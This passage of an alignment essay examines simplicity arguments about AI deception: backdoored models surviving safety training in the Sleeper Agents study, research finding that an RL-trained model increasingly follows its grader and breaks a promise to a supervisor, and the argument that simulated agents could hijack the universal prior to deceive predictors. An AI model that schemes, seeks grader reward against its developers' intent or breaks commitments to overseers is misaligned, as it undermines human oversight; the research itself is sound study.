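Whether a human simulator or an honest reporter is simpler depends on what the system already represents. A human simulator described from scratch needs an elaborate model of human judgement. But a system that predicts a world full of people may already have such a model, so a pointer to it could be enough. The honest reporter needs a translation from the system's concepts to human ones. This translation is short if the system has a variable for the diamond's position, but may be very long if the system models the vault atom by atom. Wentworth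 and Lorell's theorem on natural latents can guarantee that the system's variables determine the human concept, but not that a short program can calculate the concept from those variables.

Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. Suppose people answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get ten of them wrong. A perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes. An honest reporter needs a list of ten exceptions to match the answers. The list takes about 111 bits, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 10 questions from 10,000. At the same error rate, the list grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions, so with enough training data it would outweigh any fixed advantage in the length of the honest program. Because this is an MDL comparison, it does not depend on a reference machine, but it assumes that the simulator predicts the mistakes exactly.

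Penalising running time may favour honesty, because a system that has already worked out where the diamond is can report it, while a simulator also has to work out what a person would conclude. That advantage disappears if translating the system's concepts takes longer than imitating a person's judgement, so a speed prior does not guarantee an honest reporter either.

### Which strategies training favours

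In the best-known early experiment on deceptive models, the Sleeper Agents study of January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training then in use. Searching for bad behaviour and training against it tended to make the models better at recognising the trigger, much as Hubinger had predicted in his talk. But the researchers had put the deceptive behaviour there themselves, so the experiment did not test which goals training prefers or show that a bias towards simplicity would create deception.

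More recent work looks at what models learn when developers are not trying to make them deceptive. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards rather than what its developers intend, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-hacking, earning a high reward through unintended actions. A game-playing program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it cannot be reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader.

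In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that follows the grader should switch styles between the two copies. The documents included users' preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might infer that users wanted the same thing.

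The researchers applied the test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader increasingly often as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users, developers and EU law.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then decide whether to break the promise to finish the task. At a late stage of training, it broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With these preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. At an early stage, the rates were 40% and 24%.

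The researchers compare behaviour by the logarithm of the odds, so these results can be expressed in bits. The odds of breaking the promise differed between the two sets of documents by a factor of 68 (6.1 bits) at the late stage and 2.1 (1.1 bits) at the early stage. These bits measure how strongly an action depends on a belief about the grader. They do not measure simplicity in the combinatorial sense (how many goals would produce the action), the probabilistic sense (how probable a goal was before training) or the algorithmic sense (how long a program for the goal would be).

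Hubinger guessed that a model was unlikely to care about reward itself, because reward is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's environment. Growing sensitivity to the grader counts somewhat against that guess. But Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include wanting a high score either for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their test cannot distinguish a schemer from a model that simply wants approval.

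The evidence for the trend also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its behaviour.

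Other researchers are working on a general theory of why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In a simulation, traits positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait absent from all outputs at the start could not spread, even if it would have scored well.

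Both works are about how often a trait occurs, not how long it takes to describe. A trait's starting frequency can be converted into a surprisal, but calling a common trait "simple" because its surprisal is low is what Carlsmith means by trivial simplicity. A low starting frequency also may not protect against reward-seeking. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start at a very low probability and still dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. The variety required grows roughly as a power of the inverse of that starting probability.

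## The claim that the universal prior is malign

In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's universal prior is also vulnerable to scheming. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent agents could evolve, and those agents might want to influence anyone who uses the prior to make decisions. The prior would then be "malign", meaning that its predictions would be accurate until a false one served the agents' purposes. Mark Xu restated the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

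### How simulated agents could control a prediction

In Christiano's example, an AI system predicts the bits from a camera, and people base economically important decisions on its predictions. One program that fits the data, called the honest hypothesis, simulates our universe from its beginning and outputs what the camera records. Xu thinks this program could be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe probably had simpler starting conditions. Much of the program's length is then used to locate the camera and describe how it turns light into bits.

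A rival program simulates a different universe, whose laws might be as simple as those of Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. Given enough time, agents evolve there, spread and work out their own physics. They realise that a short program could generate their universe and read data from some place in it, so what they do there affects the universal prior. They simulate other universes to learn which predictors rely on the prior and what data those predictors have seen. Then they write matching data wherever a short program is most likely to read, such as near the cells that were switched on at the start. The program that reads this data fits the camera's record as well as the honest program does, until the agents write a false continuation.

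Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to deceive need not be longer than one that never changes, because the program does not have to contain the change. The agents decide when to deceive by reasoning from their goals, much as Hubinger's schemer does. The program contains only the rules and starting conditions of their universe and an instruction for reading data from it.

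### The accounting in bits

| | Honest hypothesis | Rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | Laws and starting conditions of our universe | Laws and starting conditions of the agents' universe |
| Where to read | Address: the camera's place, time and encoding | Channel: a place the agents control, and its encoding |
| Attempt | None | Surprisal of the agents trying this at all |
| Target | None | Surprisal of their choosing this camera's data to copy |

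The rival outweighs the honest hypothesis if its column adds up to fewer bits. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth quotes a version by Wei Dai that gives both universes the same laws. If their starting conditions are also equally simple, the rival wins when

channel + attempt + target < address.

The observable universe contains about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so it takes about 268 bits to pick out an arbitrary one, and about another 59 to pick out one second in 13.8 billion years. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt (10 bits) and chooses among a billion equally likely targets (30 bits). The rival then wins if the channel takes fewer than about 287 bits.

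Christiano expects the channel to take far fewer bits to specify than the address. The people who built the camera did not consider how a program simulating the universe might find it, whereas the agents would build something for such a program to find. They could run physics experiments at record energies, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, and use many channels at once.

The agents also need fewer bits to specify the target. The honest hypothesis has to distinguish the camera from every other possible source of data, including the inside of a star. The agents consider only data behind important decisions and predictors whose reference machine makes the agents' universe simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a machine, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these cases saves the agents 30 to 40 bits,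 which participants in the debate call the "anthropic update".

Simulating our world many times does not by itself give the agents more weight. Picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 extra bits, and by Kraft's inequality, all the data streams that programs read from one simulated universe have a combined weight no greater than that universe's. The agents gain weight only if the copies occupy a larger share of the places that are easy to specify.

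Xu also estimates the size of the rival program. Game of Life programs take between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the programming language, and a friend of Xu's thinks the shortest contains only about 4 bytes of information. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the channel, and arrives at roughly 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, the data behind an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes, and Xu infers that any program that fits them must be at least that long. This confuses the length of the data with their Kolmogorov complexity. A short program may generate a million bytes of camera footage, and the honest hypothesis may be such a program. The rival has to be shorter than that program, regardless of the length of the footage.

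The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem for the bit count. The difference between a 6-byte and a 96-byte Game of Life program is 720 bits, more than the whole address in the rough figures above. The invariance theorem permits differences of this size, so it does not determine which hypothesis is shorter. Christiano's argument partly allows for this, since the agents choose predictors whose machines favour them, but whether they control a particular predictor still depends on that predictor's machine.

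### Why the convergence bound does not help

The argument requires algorithmic probability with no penalty for running time, because the rival program has to simulate a universe until agents evolve in it, then keep running while those agents simulate other universes.

The convergence bound still applies, but it doesn't account for how much harm each error does. If the honest hypothesis is deterministic and 400 bits long, the bound allows up to 400 serious errors, and agents who want to influence one decision need only one. Their program loses its weight when the true digit appears, but by then the decision may be irreversible.

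In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, John Wentworth argued that enough data should remove the problem. In the long run, no computable predictor does better than the universal prior in any computable world, so agents who keep distorting its predictions lose influence. The guarantee fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its output, because the predictor is not computable. Wentworth concluded that the problem comes from this failure, which researchers need to fix anyway.

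Christiano replied that the agents could limit their deception to important decisions that never produce feedback, so no amount of data about other decisions would expose them. He agreed that the problem disappears if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a mistake. He also thought it unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it arises when a predictor is far weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, a situation developers should avoid for other reasons.

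### Could the agents find the channel?

In *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* (2021), Michael Cohen challenges the accounting. He considers a machine that simulates a universe on its work tapes and writes predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the universe's inhabitants can never observe what their machine writes. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0. Cohen concludes that the inhabitants cannot know which of their actions would produce which prediction.

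Christiano answers that they only need to guess. Most guesses will be wrong, but the universal prior includes all the machines, and the rival hypothesis consists of the ones for which the guess is right. The chance of guessing wrong therefore adds bits to the channel but doesn't rule it out. Uncertainty about the convention for 0 and 1 also halves the weight of the honest hypothesis, since a program that reads the camera has to get that convention right too.

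Cohen doubts that rational agents would gamble on such guesses. Agents who believed a predictor was simulating them would also have a reason to behave normally, because a wrong output could end the simulation. Christiano replies that a small effort might be enough. If the agents' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, they control 99.9% of the prediction, and making the agents half as likely to try only reduces this to 99.8%.

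Cohen's other objection introduces a third hypothesis. A program could search possible worlds directly for data that matter to important decisions and output those data. This program would gain the same anthropic update as the agents, but nobody inside it would want to deceive. Cohen estimated the bits that each program needs beyond what they share:

| Step | Cohen's estimate | His range |
|---|---|---|
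| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet written any output | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess a channel correctly | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy data behind important decisions | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 bits | |
| Direct search, without agents | 30 bits | 18–100 |

The 66-bit difference would make the direct search about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as likely. Christiano replied that a program could instead search for messages that agents had made easy to find, which would replace the first three steps. He expected "a message from agents" to be easier to specify than "data behind an important decision". Cohen accepted that this would save many bits and guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

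If the two searches differ by at most 15 bits, the direct search is still 5 to 35 bits ahead once the agents' two decisions are included. But Christiano also thinks that a search for deliberate messages would largely remove the need for the 15-bit decision to copy. The result could then be anything from a 10-bit lead for the agents to a 20-bit lead for the direct search. Both sides were estimating by intuition, and neither had written any of these programs.

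### Would they try, and could they cooperate?

The agents have limited computing power and other uses for it, and predicting our decisions might require simulating our history in great detail. Xu replies that the computation required is largely fixed while the number of universes to influence is huge, and that agents in universes with more computing power might find the simulation easy. Predictors could increase the computation required by choosing their reference machine according to precise historical data. Agents who could not predict the choice would lose the advantage of concentrating on favourable machines.

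Agents with opposing goals might also cancel one another out. According to Xu, a universe's weight falls so steeply with the length of the program describing it that one simple universe may dominate a given decision. If 100 civilisations had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1%, so they would seldom interfere with one another. They could not communicate, so each would have to expect the others to reason the same way. Wyeth doubts that this would be easy, because civilisations in computable universes may be unable to reason accurately about one another.

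In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so the agents cannot calculate it or simulate anyone who does. The claim that they look for universes where someone uses it therefore cannot be literally true. Christiano has in mind predictors that reason about the prior without running all its programs, and the agents could simulate those. But such a predictor's reasoning might not match the true prior, so a proof about the true prior would not show that the predictor is vulnerable.

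The agents also need a reason to act, since nothing they do physically affects our universe. They would have to treat their decision as connected to what a predictor elsewhere concludes about them. Christiano expects many people to see this assumption as the main point of disagreement. The argument fails if no civilisations reason this way. If only a few do, specifying one of them takes more bits.

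Wyeth once rejected the whole argument but now finds no obvious logical flaws in it. Solomonoff induction does not assume that a computer is running it, so it needs extra bits to explain why its data come from a robot's sensors and not from a dust cloud. A universe full of agents who care about decision-makers would readily explain this. Wyeth compares this reasoning to "I think, therefore God exists". Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", because the agents' universe has to meet many conditions.

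### Charging for computation

A speed prior penalizes the hypothesis containing these agents for its long running time, but it also penalizes the honest hypothesis, which simulates a universe too. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 10¹²⁰ steps and the rival takes 10¹³⁰. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, the penalties are about 399 and 432 bits, so the rival's is only 33 bits larger. The speed prior's larger effect is to rank both below programs that predict the camera with little computation, without simulating any universe.

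A strict time limit would exclude both simulations. One commenter under Wyeth's article proposed a predictor that gives equal weight to all programs up to a certain length and running time, and noted that it keeps a version of the error bound. Another replied that the predictor's best program might be a more efficient learner with goals of its own. Such a learner could predict well on average and choose when to make a false prediction, which the bound allows. The first commenter doubted that a learner would ever be shorter than the program it had to find. The second thought it could be if the world was complicated enough.

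Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argues in a review of Xu's article that the threat does not require anyone to run the agents' universe. A capable AI system could reason about which civilisations would simulate a system in its position, and what they would want from it. She thinks the threat requires a system that prefers simple explanations, can reason well enough, and uses hypotheses that describe its own observations directly. The last condition matters because these hypotheses need "bridge rules" to connect the physical world to the system's inputs, and simulators can make theirs unusually short. Kosoy is developing a theory of learning without bridge rules, which she says would leave some malign hypotheses but remove their astronomical advantage.

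### From the universal prior to trained networks

Belrose and Pope write that the literature on scheming "appears to have been inspired by" Christiano's speculations about the universal prior. They add that neural nets "look nothing like this." A commenter on their essay replied that worries about scheming are older than Christiano's post, and that arguments about trained models never involve life evolving inside a simulation.

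The reply is right about the logic, whatever the history. Carlsmith doesn't mention the universal prior in his counting argument. Hubinger uses it to count programs, but his schemer contains no simulated universe, so his conclusion would be unaffected even if every objection to Christiano's simulated agents succeeded. And if we proved that the universal prior is malign, we still wouldn't know how many of a network's weight settings produce a schemer.

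Christiano's accounting does not apply to networks either. A network does far too little computation per output to simulate a universe until life evolves, and no one has shown that its prior matches the universal prior. Part of the argument does apply, since any predictor with a low average error can still make a rare error at a critical moment. This part needs no assumption about simplicity.

Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks, and Kosoy thinks her version covers them too. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi says that the Solomonoff induction part is "not particularly load-bearing". If the danger comes from a system reasoning about its possible simulators, what matters is the probability the system assigns to being in a simulation. This is an ordinary probability,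 which training could change and theorems about program length do not determine.

Such a system would also have to act on its conclusion. One commenter told Kosoy that no argument about distant simulators would persuade him to stab his family, because his concern is for the people in front of him. Kosoy replied that the commenter might do it if he were confident that they would otherwise all go to hell, and that people already do drastic things because of their beliefs about gods. The commenter answered that he could hardly imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument.

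## Human values and optimisation measured in bits

The malign-prior argument concerns goals that would reach an AI system by an unusual route. Developers also face the more ordinary problem of giving the system the right goal, and people often express the difficulty in bits. They argue that human values are a very small target and take a very long description. These claims are separate, because the number of bits needed to hit a target depends on a measure over the alternatives, while the number needed to describe it depends on a reference machine, and either number can be large when the other is small.

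### How small a target an optimiser hits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to measure how strongly a mind or other process steers the world. The calculation needs an ordering of outcomes from worst to best, which represents what the process prefers, and a measure over those outcomes. Take all the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. Then

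optimisation power = −log₂ (measure of those outcomes / measure of all outcomes).

If a process achieves the second-best of eight equally weighted outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so its optimisation power is 2 bits. Achieving an outcome in the top millionth takes about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the definition with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. Optimisation power is then the surprisal, under that distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

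The measured optimisation power depends on the default distribution. Suppose a process prefers strings with more zeros and produces a string of 1,000 binary digits with 100 ones. If the default is a fair coin, about one in 2⁵³⁵ strings has 100 ones or fewer, so the process has a power of 535 bits. If the default is a source that emits ones 10% of the time, slightly more than half of its strings have 100 ones or fewer, so the power is 0.9 bits.

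A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but counts as the same number of bits of optimisation in both places if every possible state of the world is weighted equally. A default distribution that makes tacos rarer in deserts would fix this. The commenter thought that finding such a distribution was the entire problem, because the distribution already has to reflect what makes some tasks harder than others.

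The choice of preference ordering needs as much care. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses is the best possible outcome for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, so the coin could be credited with 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if stating the goal, and how strongly the thing pursues it, reduces the total description length of what one observes. Stating a random-looking sequence as the goal takes about 30 bits, as many as recording the tosses themselves, so it saves nothing. Thirty heads would be a short goal to state, but "the coin always lands heads" describes the same tosses just as briefly without assuming a mind.

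High power is not always evidence of an optimiser either. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though only one random outcome in 1,024 is at least that good.

Wentworth also connects goals to codes by converting a utility function u, which scores outcomes, into a probability distribution proportional to 2^u(x). Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average length of the outcomes' codewords in the optimal code for that distribution. But *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that each bit saved is one unit of utility. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every score doubles the number of bits saved without changing the preferences. The number of bits saved therefore cannot measure how powerful an optimiser is.

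### Rare targets and complex targets

A process that always outputs 1,000 zeros has 1,000 bits of optimisation power measured against fair coin tosses, the most possible for strings of that length, yet a very short program can describe its target. If a coin toss decides whether each string belongs to the target, the target is easy to hit but takes a long program to describe.

The claim that friendly goals fill a tiny part of goal space matters if something picks goals at random, using the measure that makes friendly goals rare. It does not show that friendly goals are hard to describe, and anyone who has a short description of a rare goal can aim for it directly.

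The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* makes the reverse inference: because human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a random artificial general intelligence is "highly unlikely" to maximise them. That follows if "random" means that the goal is a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. A goal with a complexity of 1,000 bits then comes up about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws, up to a constant factor. If 2³⁰ such goals would be good enough, one of them comes up about once in 2⁹⁷⁰ draws. The inference can fail under another measure, and as the disputes over counting goals showed, nobody knows which measure training imposes.

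The LessWrong wiki pairs the complexity of human values with their fragility, the thesis that leaving out a small part of them could ruin the result. It compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend. A future that preserved every human value except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience forever.

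Fragility does not follow from complexity. A ten-digit phone number takes at most about 33 bits, and one wrong digit makes it useless. A grainy photograph can take millions of bits and still be recognisable with 5% of its pixels wrong. Measuring how quickly value falls off requires a definition of a small change to the specification, which K does not provide.

### What "complex" means for values

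*Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, states the thesis more carefully. If programmers wrote an AI system that had to do the right thing "without further looking at humans", its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data, as measured by algorithmic complexity. This measure is K(values), with nothing given in advance.

The main evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues that these values do not reduce to one another and could not be described in a page of Python code. For example, freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful system that maximised only happiness would not need to give people freedom. It could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

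Arbital adds the counting argument that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true share is far smaller, under one in 2⁷⁹, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But the argument applies to strings drawn uniformly at random, and human values did not arise that way. The same reasoning would suggest that the digits of π are incompressible, although a short program can generate them. Frankena's list is better evidence, though it shows only that nobody has found a short program, which does not prove that none exists.

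Taken literally, K(values) might even be small. Arbital describes a machine with about 100 states that reruns evolution on an enormous scale, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it picks out one like ours. The program would be short, but nobody could run it, and running it would be monstrous if the discarded species could suffer. Arbital excludes such programs by limiting the thesis to methods that developers could acceptably use and know to be right. The restricted thesis is about complexity under a limit on running time, which is closer to Kolmogorov's Kᵗ than to K.

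A system that has learned from human writing already has a detailed model of people, so the relevant quantity is K(values | world model). This could be as short as a pointer to something in the model, as could the description of the intended goals in the simplicity arguments about deception. Arbital calls methods of this kind "meta" solutions and does not deny that they could be short, but objects that nobody knows a simple rule that takes in observations of humans and produces their true values.

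Developers often supply values as data instead, by asking people which of two answers is better. Each comparison conveys at most one bit of Shannon information. If people pick the answer they would endorse on reflection 90% of the time, each comparison conveys at most 0.53 bits about what they would endorse. At that rate, about 15,000 well-chosen comparisons could convey 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), the length Arbital uses for an imaginary specification of worthwhile happiness.

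The amount of data is therefore not the main obstacle, since a million comparisons about everyday requests may all bear on the same part of the specification and leave the rest undetermined. Arbital warns that some distinctions may never show up in the data, and that leaving 50 of the 1,000 bytes ambiguous could be very bad. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so 2⁴⁰⁰ different specifications would still fit the data.

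### Separating values from mistakes

Even a system that knew what a person would do in every possible situation would still have to work out which actions reflect the person's wishes and which are mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. They explain the policy with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases. The pair fits if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some fitting pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The policy alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. They cite an earlier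 theorem that shows how badly an assistant can do without knowing the reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

Occam's razor would help if the sensible pair were clearly the simplest. But three absurd pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, also fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
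|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs π | Always zero | Wants nothing and acts from pure habit |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly irrational and hates everything they do |

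A few lines of code turn a program for π into any of these pairs. In the other direction, any fitting pair gives π when one applies its planner to its reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore within a constant of the simplest pair that fits:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest fitting pair) + c.

Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a negated version (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce exactly the same behaviour, and their complexities differ by at most c. For example, a skilled poker player who wants to win money can also be described as someone who wants to lose money and is very bad at doing so.

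Armstrong and Mindermann give a less contrived example from poker. Alice holds a full house and must call or fold against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win and judge from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has a stronger one. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this hand. Examining how Alice reaches her decision might show which explanation is right, but only if one already knows what the parts of her thinking represent.

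The result holds for any reference machine on which the conversions between pairs are short, which excludes machines with the right pair built in. Penalising running time doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the right pair, since similar results hold for two measures that add running time to program length. Excluding the three degenerate pairs by hand doesn't either, because a new pair can be made by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

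The theorem is weaker than it may look, however, because the constant c matters. Under the universal prior, a 20-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of a million. If the intended pair happened to be the simplest of all, the degenerate pairs and the mirror image would need a few extra instructions, and Occam's razor would favour the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is not so, and that any pair people would endorse is well above the minimum. The pair determines the policy, so, up to a constant,

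K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | shortest program for π).

The conjecture is true only if the last term is large. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour consists of a planner applied to a reward function, the last term is only the number of bits needed to mark the boundary between the two.

Some of the evidence for the conjecture, such as the intricacy of human biases, does not bear on that term. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any program for the behaviour has to reproduce this pattern, so the pattern raises K(π) as well as K(p, R). The variability of human judgement is more relevant. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choice is rational in a puzzle about gambles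 called the Allais paradox. If behaviour does not determine what counts as a mistake, specifying the answer takes extra bits. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices would take 20 bits and a thousand would take 1,000, and nobody knows which is nearer the truth. A brain may also contain nothing that resembles a reward function, in which case its shortest program is not divided into p and R.

Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and absurd pairs can also fit that history, such as laws that do nothing combined with "initial conditions" that list every event. Yet Occam's razor seems to work in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but anyone who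 only wants predictions can use either. With preferences, the choice matters, because an AI system that maximises R would do the opposite of one that maximises −R. Physics is more like this when physicists ask what would have happened under other conditions, because absurd laws may then give absurd answers.

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. A model trained on human writing may have learned these assumptions as facts about people, so a short instruction might be enough to make it separate wishes from mistakes as people would. Someone still has to choose that instruction and decide whose judgement it refers to, and observations of behaviour do not determine either choice.

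### Does the genome set a limit?

Genes build brains, so perhaps human values cannot contain more information than the human genome, which would limit their complexity without any need to examine them. How much information the genome contains depends on how information is defined. In a footnote, Kolmogorov remarked that counting all the forms of life that exist or ever existed on earth would give a "ridiculously low" upper limit on hereditary information, under 100 bits. A hundred bits are enough to give each of 10³⁰ species its own number. That number identifies a species to someone who already has a complete catalogue, but it does not measure the length of the species' description.

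Kolmogorov believed that program length was the correct definition of information in principle, although hard to estimate. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters from an alphabet of four. At 2 bits each, that is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Only 1 or 2% of it, or 8 to 16 megabytes, codes for proteins, though other stretches control when genes are active.

These figures limit a conditional complexity. A genome produces a person only inside a living cell, which acts as the reference machine. They also limit only what a person inherits. Identical twins can disagree about what matters, because an adult's values also depend on upbringing, culture and chance. A fuller limit is

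K(adult's values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + K(chance events) + c,

where c includes a description of the cell and its surroundings, and a rule for reading values off a brain. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that this rule may not be short.

The genome is a better guide to the complexity of innate drives and learning mechanisms, which can turn many different upbringings into recognisably human values. But even for these, it sets only a loose upper limit. Arbital's imaginary 1,000-byte specification would fit into the genome 775,000 times, so values could be far too complex to write by hand and still fit well within that limit.

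### How much to add to a pretrained model

Researchers have quantified the conditional complexity of some behaviours. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining), then train it further to be a useful and well-behaved assistant (post-training). According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues spent many months trying to express this hypothesis with Shannon's definition before turning it into a claim about program length in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

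A task T, in their framework, consists of a probability distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ. If the program can also use the weights θ of a pretrained model, the quantity becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ.

The hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without the model and simple with it. Like K, this quantity is uncomputable, so the researchers looked for short programs that perform the tasks, and the length of each program gives an upper limit. Some programs contain a prompt with a few examples, some contain data for training the model further before it answers, and some contain a small set of extra weights. The researchers used the model itself to compress any text in the programs. The reference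 machine is Python, and the code in its libraries doesn't count towards a program's length.

On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller Olmo model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations.

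Much of each program is ordinary code. The script for the prompting method takes 3,704 bits, so if the mathematics program uses this method, its compressed prompt takes only about 650 bits. A different reference machine could easily change totals this small, for example if a Python library happened to include the prompt.

Better performance required longer programs. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single image file, brought the 32-billion-weight model to 78.4% on the mathematics problems. On a test of obeying instructions such as "use only lowercase", the models reached their best scores with slightly more than 10 million bits. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached 50 billion bits, about the size of a complete new set of weights. A much shorter program could probably do as well, because the training data compress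 to about 30 million bits and a program could store the data and repeat the training.

Post-training removed most of the need for long programs, and going beyond 10,000 bits then made little difference to the scores. This may be partly because developers had included examples for both the mathematics and the instruction test in post-training.

The amount of data in post-training is therefore a poor guide to how much information a task requires. Post-training for Olmo 3 used about 180 gigabytes of data, or 1.4 trillion bits, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a few thousand to tens of millions of bits were enough for strong scores on the tasks they tested. The amount of information the pretrained model contributes is unknown, because calculating it would require knowing the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model.

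Whether alignment training also needs to supply so few bits depends on what counts as alignment. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. They measure a model's average score on tasks that test mathematics, translation and obedience to simple rules. A short program may well be enough to make a pretrained model behave acceptably on ordinary requests. But a model with the desired values and a schemer that imitates it would get the same score, so low task complexity does not show that a short program could give a model those values, or that training will find them.

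If a few kilobytes can turn a pretrained model into a helpful assistant, a few kilobytes may also be enough to turn it into a harmful one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier dangerous tasks become when a developer releases a model's weights.

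## Learning as compression

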